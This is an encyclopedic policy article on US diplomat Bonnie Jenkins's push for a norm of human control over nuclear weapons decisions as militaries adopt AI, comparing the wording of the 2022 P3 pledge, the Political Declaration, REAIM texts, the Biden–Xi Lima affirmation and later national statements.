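# Bonnie Jenkins on human control of nuclear weapons decisions and AI

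## Jenkins's position and her case for a shared norm

Bonnie Jenkins, an American diplomat and arms control specialist, was the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security under President Joe Biden from July 2021 to December 2024. In that office she argued that a human being must take part in any use of nuclear weapons, no matter how much armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). She also argued that all countries, including those without nuclear weapons, should accept this as a norm, meaning a standard of conduct that governments expect of one another without a binding treaty.

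The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported broad agreement among workshop participants that parts of nuclear command systems already contain AI, mainly in early warning and signals processing, and that more would be added in small steps.

The under secretary is the State Department's senior official for arms control. According to Meridian's biographical page *T.H. Bonnie Jenkins*, Jenkins oversaw three bureaus, covering arms control and deterrence, nonproliferation, and political-military affairs. Under President Obama, she had coordinated American efforts to keep materials for weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. The office has no authority over nuclear forces. Jenkins could explain American policy and ask other governments to match it, but the president and the Defense Department decide how the American launch system works.

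### The terms

Nuclear employment means actually using nuclear weapons, as distinct from possessing them or deploying them on missiles, submarines and aircraft. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system of people, sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders to nuclear forces. A US president facing an incoming attack would have tens of minutes at best to choose a response, and possibly far less, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. This time limit makes software that sorts warning data faster appealing.

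A speaker in the *PONI Live Debate* at CSIS, a Washington think tank, defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. The breadth of that definition matters because AI can influence a launch decision through a prediction or recommendation, even if it doesn't make the decision itself.

With a human in the loop, a system cannot take an action until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

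The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. Diplomats call them the P5, and the three Western ones the P3. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal, also have nuclear weapons but belong to neither group. At the treaty's 2022 review conference, the P3 pledged to keep human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons.

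### What she said, and to whom

On 16 February 2023 Jenkins spoke in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," she said, as Reuters reported. Her invitation covered military AI in general, but one of the declaration's twelve proposals was that states should keep human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on the use of nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. China sent a delegation to the summit. The hosts had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

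She was more direct seven months later, in an interview with Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster, during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly in September 2023. "There has to be a human involved in any kind of nuclear employment," she said in VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena*. She said countries should adopt the rule "even if they don't have nuclear weapons", because the more of them did so, "the more we can make it a real norm for all countries". She was describing the Political Declaration, which still had its nuclear clause until a revised text dropped it that November.

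Jenkins's next statement focused more narrowly on the P5. In *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence*, her testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 May, Jenkins (2024) listed measures that the United States wanted from the group: crisis communication channels, notification of ballistic missile launches, and a commitment to keep a "human in the loop" for the "command, control, and employment of nuclear weapons". The P3 already supported human control, she said, and "Russia and the PRC [People's Republic of China] should join us in this commitment". But she also testified that Russia refused to discuss arms control unless Washington stopped supporting Ukraine, and that China had declined a second meeting after preliminary talks the previous November.

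Read literally, "command, control, and employment" would require a person to authorise steps well before any launch order, including some of the processing of warning data, where the Federation of American Scientists workshop located much of the AI now in use. The VOA wording covers only the use of the weapons. "Involved" is also looser than "in the loop", since an officer who only relays an order is involved. Jenkins probably did not intend the literal reading, because the phrase is shorthand in a list and she returned to the P3's agreed formula in the next sentence.

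There is still a good historical argument for the wider wording. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it had malfunctioned and held off telling his superiors. The Washington Examiner recalled the episode in its report on the declaration. Petrov monitored warnings and had no power to launch weapons, so a rule covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons would not have required a human in his role.

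Some of this language is the department's more than Jenkins's own. Her sentence to the Senate about actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" repeats almost word for word the P3's 2022 pledge, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The February 2023 declaration also used this wording, and any official in her post would have done the same. In her VOA remarks, she speaks conversationally, in her own words, and explains why she asks states without nuclear weapons to sign up.

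Jenkins did not raise human control of nuclear weapons decisions every time she spoke about military AI. In *Meeting the 21st Century's Security Challenges Together*, a speech in Wellington on 8 March, Jenkins (2024) praised the Political Declaration and its 52 endorsers without mentioning nuclear employment, which the declaration no longer covered. In her Senate testimony two months later, she discussed the declaration under emerging technology and human control among the nuclear measures for the P5. She had urged all countries to adopt the rule in September 2023, but in her testimony she asked only two to do so.

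Jenkins became a visiting professor on 1 January 2025, according to George Washington University's *Ambassador Bonnie Denise Jenkins Appointed Shapiro Visiting Professor of International Affairs* (2024). She has since lectured on the decline of arms control, as described in the Dean Rusk International Law Center's *Ambassador Bonnie Jenkins presents "The Erosion of Arms Control, Multilateralism, and the Rule of Law"*. No later statement by her on AI and nuclear weapons has been found, so her known position is the one she took as an official.

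### Why a norm, and whether it would restrain anyone

Jenkins explained her reliance on norms in *Revitalizing Arms Control*, an essay that followed the Aspen Strategy Group's summer workshop of 2023. She wrote about new military technology in general and did not mention human control of nuclear weapons. However, she gave the Political Declaration as an example of the norms she wanted, and at the time it included the nuclear clause. Her case for a nuclear norm therefore combines the essay's general argument with what she told VOA.

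Jenkins did little to defend the rule itself. The closest she came was a passage in the essay about AI systems that are poorly designed, insufficiently tested or run by operators who do not understand their limits, and about the knock-on effects of new technology on "decision-making processes". Perhaps she saw no need to defend it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, saw a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in nuclear launches. It is harder to say what a norm adds to that consensus.

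Jenkins began from the claim that arms control has never consisted only of treaties. She wrote that it also includes non-binding commitments, joint statements, codes of conduct and crisis hotlines, which "play a pivotal role in protecting our security" by building understanding and discouraging reckless behaviour. Her point became more pressing in 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February with no successor and the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that governments are unlikely to rebuild the old treaty-based approach. It credits international concern about AI with modest progress on nuclear risk outside the traditional formats.

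One can accept Jenkins's definition and still doubt the declaration's effect. The Washington Examiner called it "a far cry from a treaty that might restrain militaries", and the State Department's deputy spokesman, Vedant Patel, spoke only of "beginning a process of building international consensus". Jenkins's own evidence also leaves room for doubt. The great success she cited in the essay was the destruction of the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles, which governments completed in July 2023 under a binding treaty with inspectors. She also wrote that Russia had violated nearly every arms control agreement it had signed, and a government that breaks treaties has even less reason to honour a pledge.

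Jenkins replied in her Senate testimony that risk reduction tools, including norms, "strengthen our ability to rally the international community" when countries like Russia disregard their commitments. They also gave Washington a basis for criticising China's refusal to discuss nuclear risks. So the norm is supposed to work by damaging the reputation of governments that breach it. That is a fair answer when other governments can see the breach.

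Governments often cannot see when another country violates a norm on AI, for reasons Jenkins gave herself. She wrote in the essay that AI is "a general-purpose enabling technology", that much of it comes from companies and open research, and that military uses may lack the "fingerprints" that arms control inspectors depend on. She concluded that governments need new kinds of measures alongside the traditional ones. But the same facts also weaken the case for an unverified norm. Satellite images can show a missile silo but not software that ranks warnings or proposes responses. A government could reduce its human in the loop to a formality with a software update, and other countries would see no violation to rally opposition against.

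The precedent she relied on does not share this weakness. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are fired from the earth's surface to hit a satellite in orbit. That December the UN General Assembly backed the pledge by 155 votes to 9, and by May 2024, Jenkins told the Senate, 37 other countries had made the same pledge. Other countries can detect a violation by tracking the debris from the destroyed satellite, but a change inside a nuclear command system leaves nothing to track.

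Jenkins hoped technology would help with verification. In the essay she mentioned State Department-sponsored research on quantum sensing for on-site inspections, and an interest in using AI to collect and analyse verification data. In October 2022 the department had also asked its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, to study how AI and related technologies would affect arms control, nonproliferation and verification. The board's 68-page report was published on 16 November 2023. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023), the board found that AI could reveal early signs of a nuclear weapons programme, including subtle changes in a country's capability or intent. It urged the department to work with the intelligence agencies to build early detection, and warned that AI would probably lower the barriers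 to biological and chemical weapons.

The nuclear findings in Nextgov's account all concern detecting weapons programmes, not launch decisions, so they do little to support Jenkins's norm. A method for finding a hidden programme cannot easily establish whether an officer in a known programme still has to consent to a launch.

An unverifiable pledge has a better defence than the one she offered. Leaders have their own reasons to keep the launch decision, since handing it to a machine would mean giving up their greatest power. A pledge that matches what governments already want can hold without inspectors, but it restrains hardly anyone who was not already restrained. It still gives rivals some reassurance, and it gives officials a text to cite when a colleague in their own government proposes to automate one more step. These benefits seem worth having, though they are much less than a check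 on an adversary.

Jenkins also wanted governments to settle norms early, while the technology was "still emerging and maturing". She acknowledged that governments that move too quickly may get "locked in" to an approach that does not fit what militaries later do, while those that wait may lose the chance to influence it. She did not say how to avoid getting locked in. A non-binding text is at least easy to amend, but it is just as easy to weaken, as the United States did when it removed the nuclear clause from its own declaration nine months after publishing it.

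A greater danger than the nuclear rule becoming obsolete is that governments will keep obeying it after it has lost most of its effect. The requirement for a human does not depend on any particular kind of AI. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, reported concern in discussions among its scientific advisers that a human in the loop may be "a necessary but insufficient approach" as the technology around nuclear forces changes (NTI, 2025). In 2023 Jenkins wrote that the AI that militaries were exploring looked more like logistics and personnel systems than like chatbots. Two years later, the workshop participants were describing AI in early warning. A norm that covers only who gives the order does not limit this expansion in AI's uses, and people tend to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

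The most distinctive part of her case is her appeal to countries without nuclear weapons. A rule that only its author follows is a national policy, and only other countries can turn it into a norm. CNAS, another Washington think tank, made a similar point about the whole declaration in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), calling it a unilateral statement that the United States could broaden by working with its closest allies.

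An obvious objection is that most of these countries have no nuclear weapons, so their signatures would not change any launch system. The anti-satellite vote illustrates the problem. Russia and China, which have both destroyed satellites with such missiles, were among the nine countries that voted against, and neither had made the pledge by the time Jenkins testified.

She gave the Senate a partial answer, saying that the United States was working with partners in the NPT review process to "increase pressure on Russia and the PRC" to be more open and to talk about risk reduction. Nearly all the treaty's members are states without nuclear weapons, so their views carry some weight there. A rule about human control also has practical meaning for the few that play a part in nuclear operations. Denmark hosts an American missile-warning radar in Greenland, and several NATO members with no nuclear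 weapons of their own host American nuclear bombs.

China accepted a version of the principle in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it in bilateral talks rather than by joining a multilateral text. Jenkins had hoped the Political Declaration would extend the principle to all other countries, but the text, which had 55 endorsers by May 2024, did not include it.

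## The 2022 commitment and the clause dropped from the declaration

The wording that Jenkins repeated to the Senate in 2024 grew out of a recommendation in the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* urged the government to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commissioners wanted the declaration included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy, and they wanted Washington to press Russia and China to make the same commitment.

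The commissioners believed they were describing existing policy, under which any use requires the president's explicit authorisation. They conceded that nobody could verify such pledges, but argued that a government which trusts its rivals not to build risky launch systems has less reason to build one itself. They did not explain where that trust would come from, and they acknowledged in a footnote that leaders who trust machines more than their own officers might automate anyway. Their rule concerned who authorises a strike and allowed AI elsewhere in the system. In another footnote, they accepted its use in early warning and in cross-checking sensors.

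Chris McGuire worked for the commission and then at the White House, where he proposed the sentence in mid-2021. On the podcast ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* he recalled the Defense Department's reaction as "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" He said the sentence "slipped into the review almost because they had bigger fish to fry". McGuire was recalling his own idea about five years later, but Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council staff, said on the same podcast that nuclear specialists were then worrying about delayed weapons programmes, China and Russia, and saw little reason to bring AI into nuclear policy. If they are right, some of the sentence's wording may not have been closely negotiated.

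Vaddi also remembered the posture review coming first, with Britain and France adopting versions of its sentence later in 2022. But the Pentagon released the review on 27 October, after Britain's defence AI strategy (15 June) and the P3's joint paper (dated 29 July). Vaddi may still be right about which was drafted first. The Pentagon had sent Congress a classified version of the review in March, according to NNSA (2022), the agency that maintains American warheads. If that version already had the sentence, American officials could have used it as a model for the joint paper.

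### What the words require

The UK government promised in its June strategy to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The promise explicitly allows for AI in nuclear systems. It puts politicians in control but doesn't specify which steps they must control. The government also encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

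The 2022 commitment came six weeks later, as one of nine risk reduction measures in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three governments offered the list to the NPT review conference as material it could endorse. Their paper does not mention AI, so the commitment applies equally to a launch system that follows fixed rules. The commitment opens with "Consistent with long-standing policy", so none of the three was promising to change anything.

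They promised to maintain "human control and involvement". Control suggests that a person's decision settles what happens, while involvement means only that a person takes part. An officer who must pass on a machine's order is involved but controls nothing. A commander who set a machine's launch conditions a year ago, and could still switch it off, has some control but is hardly involved when it fires. The pledge excludes both arrangements because it requires control as well as involvement. It is less clear whether the pledge allows a human on the loop, and the paper has no definitions that would settle this.

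The promise covers "all actions critical to" a decision, and "critical" limits it more than any other word. Nearly every computer in a nuclear command system contributes to a decision, and nobody could put a person at every step. But the three governments gave no test for what is critical. Software that labels a radar track as a missile is covered if "critical" means any action that could change the leaders' decision, but not if it means only the last few steps before launch. Each government applies the word to its own systems in secret and can change its interpretation without telling anyone.

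"Informing" takes the pledge well beyond the commission's advice, which dealt only with authorisation. Warning of an attack, assessing it and drafting the options for a response all inform a decision, though it is hard to say how much human control each needs without working through cases. The wording requires people to be involved but does not exclude AI from these tasks. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* misread it when it reappeared in 2023, describing it as keeping the technology from "any involvement" in nuclear employment. McGuire called the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong", and expected AI to be hugely useful in early warning.

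The word "executing" extends the pledge beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons, to sending the order and launching them. Vaddi imagined a president approving a single option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would attack their targets without separate approval for each strike. He said the United States has no such nuclear weapons but might see benefits in them in thirty years. Under the 2022 wording, a person would still have to control every critical step of that attack. McGuire insisted on a human for the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expected that AI might make some of the later decisions once the weapons were flying. The pledge is not limited to the first decision, so McGuire, who proposed the idea, would accept less human control than the three governments promised.

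The word "sovereign" probably served to reassure the three states that each alone decides about its own weapons, with no say for allies or international bodies. It does not specify who within a state decides. A president, a prime minister or an officer with delegated authority could each make a sovereign decision, so the joint text is looser on this point than Britain's "political control".

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) also uses the phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing", but the words around it differ from the P3's. It refers to "a human 'in the loop'" where the P3 had "human control and involvement". In ordinary usage that is stricter, since the system has to wait for a person's authorisation, although the review puts the phrase in quotation marks and does not define it. The review also specifies that the decisions are made "by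 the President" and are to "initiate and terminate" nuclear employment, so a machine may neither start nor end a nuclear exchange. Choices made in between, such as a second strike or a change of target, fit better under the P3's broader wording, "concerning nuclear weapons employment".

The sentence ends a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches, after assurances that American missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that the president would have time to deliberate. The paragraph does not mention AI either. The Pentagon presented human control as one more safeguard against accidents.

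### From three governments to every government

When Jenkins launched the Political Declaration in February 2023, the nuclear clause was the second of its twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces in full. The State Department had taken the P3's wording and replaced "we will maintain" with "States should maintain". This turned a promise by three governments about their own arsenals into a weaker recommendation to every government, most of which had no nuclear weapons.

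No state publicly endorsed the declaration for more than eight months. The United States had still announced no endorsements when *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, appeared on 30 October. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states and a revised text.

The revised version, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures and does not mention nuclear weapons. It keeps ten of the February practices, with edits, and moves the promise of continued discussions to a closing list of commitments. Only the nuclear clause was dropped entirely. The revision also removes a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the measure on taking care with military AI and adds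 automation bias to the measure on training.

The declaration can still apply to software in a nuclear command system. In their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Pentagon advisers Steene and Jenks (2023) explained that "military AI capabilities" include decision support and the merging of intelligence and surveillance data. A government that endorsed the declaration should therefore test its warning software rigorously, train the people who use it and have senior officials oversee its development, but the declaration no longer commits it to keeping a human in control of the nuclear decision that the software informs.

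### Why the clause went

The fullest explanation comes from an outsider, Michael Depp, then a researcher at CNAS. Depp (2024) writes in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many signatories were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. The worry is that a rule about the proper way to decide on a nuclear strike implies that there is a proper way, which a government that wants the weapons abolished may not want to endorse.

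Depp named no government and gave no source, and he made at least one mistake about the changes, reporting that the promise of continued discussions had been deleted when it had only been moved. His explanation is still plausible, because the endorsers that the U.S. State Department (2023) listed that November included Ireland, Malta and San Marino, all parties to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

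American officials said less about the missing clause. Shawn Steene had helped to develop the declaration, but he and Jenks went through the new text paragraph by paragraph without mentioning the omission. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary in Jenkins's part of the State Department, came closer to addressing it in a press briefing, the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction in the Hemisphere* (2024). She said the United States had "heard from many countries as to their comfort level" and what they would like to see in the declaration. She was talking about the whole document, so her remark is consistent with Depp's account but doesn't confirm it. She also described a meeting that week with Western Hemisphere governments, including supporters of a nuclear ban. Someone there argued that, for many countries, getting rid of nuclear weapons would complete the work of risk reduction.

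The nuclear-armed governments behind the revised 2023 declaration had all made the same pledge in 2022, so resistance from nuclear-armed states doesn't explain well why the clause was dropped.

If Depp is right, some states without nuclear weapons, whose support Jenkins's plan depended on, would not sign a text that contained the rule, so the State Department dropped the clause to get their signatures. This was clearly a loss for the nuclear norm, but it was a reasonable trade for the declaration, since dozens of countries joined. The drafters had also made many other changes to win those countries over, and the clause may not have been the only obstacle.

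American policy did not change. The clause had repeated a promise the United States had already made in the P3 paper and then in the posture review, and both still stood. In March 2023 the State Department had told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that the United States "has committed to fulfilling all of these best practices", which then included the nuclear clause. Dropping the clause withdrew a request to other countries but did not release the United States from its own commitment. Depp likewise expected no significant effect on American policy. In 2026 Vaddi told ChinaTalk that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, the department's human-in-the-loop position had not changed.

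Depp wanted Washington to take the dropped clause to the P5 and, if Russia and China refused, to gather support for the P3 pledge among the other NPT members. He also wanted India, Pakistan and Israel to join the pledge or adopt national policies. In her Senate testimony two months later, Jenkins proposed much the same steps.

### Seoul and A Coruña

The wording returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, which governments adopted at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. The Blueprint repeats the whole P3 phrase, from "human control and involvement" to "nuclear weapons employment", and adds that it is without prejudice to the "ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". That addition addresses the objection Depp described, because it lets a government accept the rule without appearing to accept the weapons. However, the obligation became weaker again. The P3 wrote that "we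 will" maintain control, and the State Department wrote that "States should". The Blueprint calls maintaining control "especially crucial" but does not specify who must do it.

South Korea's foreign ministry counted 61 endorsing countries, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The P3 were among them, as was Pakistan, which Depp had listed six months earlier as a nuclear-armed state with no statement on human control. China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial dialogue but did not endorse the text. The hosts had not invited Russia.

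China may not have objected to the Blueprint's nuclear sentence, though Fortune's headline for an AFP report, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), suggests that it did. The Blueprint is a non-binding text about military AI in general, and the Chinese embassy in Seoul gave AFP no immediate comment. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on a narrower sentence on the same subject.

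The wording was dropped at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026. The 28-paragraph outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, has no nuclear clause. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at first, and that neither the United States nor China did. The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45 and still includes neither country.

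In September 2025, an expert commission attached to the summits had gone much further, calling for a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, the proposal's absence from the outcome document was no surprise, since nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This is an inference from their interests and votes. It explains the missing treaty proposal better than the missing sentence, because Britain, France and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, signed in A Coruña and had already accepted the sentence in Seoul.

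The votes suggest that Depp's explanation no longer covers the whole problem. In 2025 the UN General Assembly backed human control over nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The text, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". With abolition written into it, a large majority of countries without nuclear weapons supported the kind of rule Jenkins had asked them to support, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, as RSIS noted.

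The nearest substitute in *Pathways to Action* is a paragraph on decision support, under which AI should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It applies to software that informs a nuclear decision just as it does to other military software. But the degree of human involvement need only be "appropriate" to the context, the function and the risks, so a government that signed in A Coruña can decide for itself how much human involvement a nuclear decision requires.

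## The Biden–Xi affirmation and what governments have said since

While the rule moved in and out of multilateral texts, American officials were also asking China for it directly, though they had few chances to do so. On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart met Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, in Washington for the first talks of this kind in nearly five years. Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, reported no specific result and no date for a second round. Afterwards, neither government listed AI among the subjects discussed. China's list did include cooperation among the P5, and the United States had proposed to the P5 that year that all five keep a human in the loop.

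Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo (2024), in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, that China had brought no proposals. It had not taken up even the most modest American one, advance notice of missile tests, although it already had a similar arrangement with Russia. She attributed much of the difficulty to "fundamental disagreement over basic concepts", beginning with transparency, which Washington regards as stabilising. A pledge of human control was one of the few American requests China could grant without revealing anything about its forces.

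There was no second round of nuclear talks. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry confirmed that it was holding off on the talks and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*).

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, principal deputy assistant secretary in Jenkins's arms control bureau, told journalists in the Asia-Pacific region that a decision on nuclear employment "would only be made by a human being". He said in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024) that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". Jenkins made her own appeal to the Senate on 15 May.

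Alexandra Bell, a deputy assistant secretary in the same bureau, repeated the request in Geneva on 25 July, during a preparatory session for the next NPT review conference. In *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, Bell (2024) quoted the P3's promise in full and said it was essential "to draw this clear red line" on AI and automation. She also reported that the P5 had reached no consensus on the American proposals, including the one on keeping a human in the loop.

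Dean and Bell described the same commitment, but Dean mentioned only the decision, while Bell also included the actions that inform and execute it. China eventually accepted something close to Dean's version.

### The sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, for the last time before Biden left office. The White House (2024) reported that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

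China published the same sentence with one word changed. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both governments' summaries, and the Chinese one has "stressed" where the American one has "affirmed". A day later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) also used "affirmed" and listed the sentence among the meeting's "common understandings". The match is good evidence that Beijing had accepted the words, because each government writes its own summary and can leave things out. China's first summary, for instance, omitted a line in the American one about developing military AI prudently. China had never made such a statement about human control before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

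All three texts place the sentence in a passage about the two countries' dialogue on AI. At their previous summit, in Woodside, California, in November 2023, the presidents had agreed to work on AI risks. With the arms control talks suspended, the sentence probably came out of the AI dialogue. That would fit Perry World House's suggestion that governments may agree more easily on AI in the nuclear field than on other nuclear questions.

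Jenkins was still in office, but neither the White House nor the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned her in its account of the meeting. Vaddi, then on the National Security Council staff, later told ChinaTalk that "the United States" had worked on a Chinese statement for a couple of years, and credited no one by name. Jenkins and her officials had made the public case, but it is not known who negotiated the sentence.

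Vaddi called the Biden–Xi affirmation "much simpler, less expansive" than the 2022 American policy it grew out of. That policy covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear employment. The affirmation mentions only the decision itself, so it does not cover the software used to warn a leader of an attack or the systems that carry an order to the missiles.

The Biden–Xi sentence is weaker than the P3's in two other ways. The P3 made a promise ("we will maintain"), while Biden and Xi affirmed a "need" without promising to meet it. Their sentence also omits the word "involvement", which in the P3's text rules out a launch based on conditions a leader set long before.

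It is also unclear how many decisions the sentence covers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Christopher Ford (2026), who performed the duties of Jenkins's office in 2020, considered whether AI might run a nuclear war on its own once an all-out exchange had begun. He saw some logic in the idea but thought it "would hardly be consistent" with what Biden and Xi had said. But "the decision to use nuclear weapons" can also mean only the first one, as in McGuire's version of the rule.

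### Was it worth having?

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the American summary would present the sentence "as an agreement". The published text uses only the word "affirmed", and Vaddi said, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". He still considered getting the same sentence into both summaries a win, and McGuire added that Chinese officials are "rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy". Vaddi's description seems more accurate, because the two governments published parallel summaries of a conversation, with no definitions or next step.

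Ford thought the pledge "low-hanging fruit", since leaders were unlikely to give up this power anyway. He did offer a counterexample in Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system apparently designed to launch the country's remaining missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the General Staff. As far as Ford knows, Russia still has it in service. The United States and China therefore gave up little by making the pledge, but Russia, which was not party to it, might have had to give up more.

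In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he saw no "imminent risk" of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. But he worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might never agree on "basically anything in those spaces", so he argued that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there".

On that defence, the value of the sentence depends on what follows it. Sullivan would not predict further steps, and he said the incoming Trump administration had given no assurances. A reporter asked whether China had changed its position since declining to endorse the Seoul Blueprint two months before. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," Sullivan replied. "We had this agreement today." But China may not have changed its position, since the sentence in the Seoul Blueprint was much broader.

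The Arms Control Association found that, as of July 2026, there were no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states about putting the principle into practice. The record up to then supports Ford's view.

### What other governments wrote

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now endorsed human control of nuclear weapons decisions in some form. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from North Korea or Israel. The statements it quotes from after the Lima meeting differ in the steps they cover.

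| Source of the wording | Wording | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
| Pakistan, submission to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decisions on use |
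| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons systems; no mention of nuclear weapons in this sentence |
| India, Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Any decision about nuclear weapons |
| United States, report to the 2026 NPT review conference | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use |
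| Russia, report to the same conference (unofficial translation) | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified |
| France, report to the same conference | Refers to the 2022 commitment | Informing and executing |

Section 1638 almost complements the Lima sentence on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress assumed that the president decides, and declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive" human action before anyone carries out the order. Positive action means that somebody has to act, so an arrangement in which officers only watch and can intervene would not satisfy it. The provision does not cover the information that reaches the president. As a statement of policy, it gives a court little to enforce, but a new administration cannot simply drop it because it is in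 a statute.

The Trump administration's 2026 report to the review conference keeps the Biden administration's policy, including the human in the loop, with one change. This partly answers the question Sullivan could not. The 2022 posture review had applied the rule to "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, and the 2026 report omits those words. The rule might now be broader without the undefined word "critical", but without "all actions" a government could argue that one person somewhere in the process is enough. Nothing in the report suggests that the administration intended either effect.

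India's statement is short but firmly worded. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri said that decisions "will remain" under human control, whereas Biden and Xi had only affirmed the need for it. The phrase "regarding nuclear weapons" could cover decisions about deployment and alert levels as well as use. Pakistan said that it supports the principle and urges "all nuclear-weapon states to endorse" it. "Nuclear-weapon states" means only the P5, so the sentence is more a request to others than a promise about Pakistan's own arsenal, although Pakistan had already endorsed the fuller wording in Seoul.

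China's white paper called for human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". Since a nuclear missile is a weapons system, this wording may cover the execution of an order, which the Lima sentence does not. But responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a leader can be responsible for a decision that a machine in effect made.

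In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that responsibility for using force lies with the human decision-maker. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. Pakistan had endorsed the term "meaningful human control".

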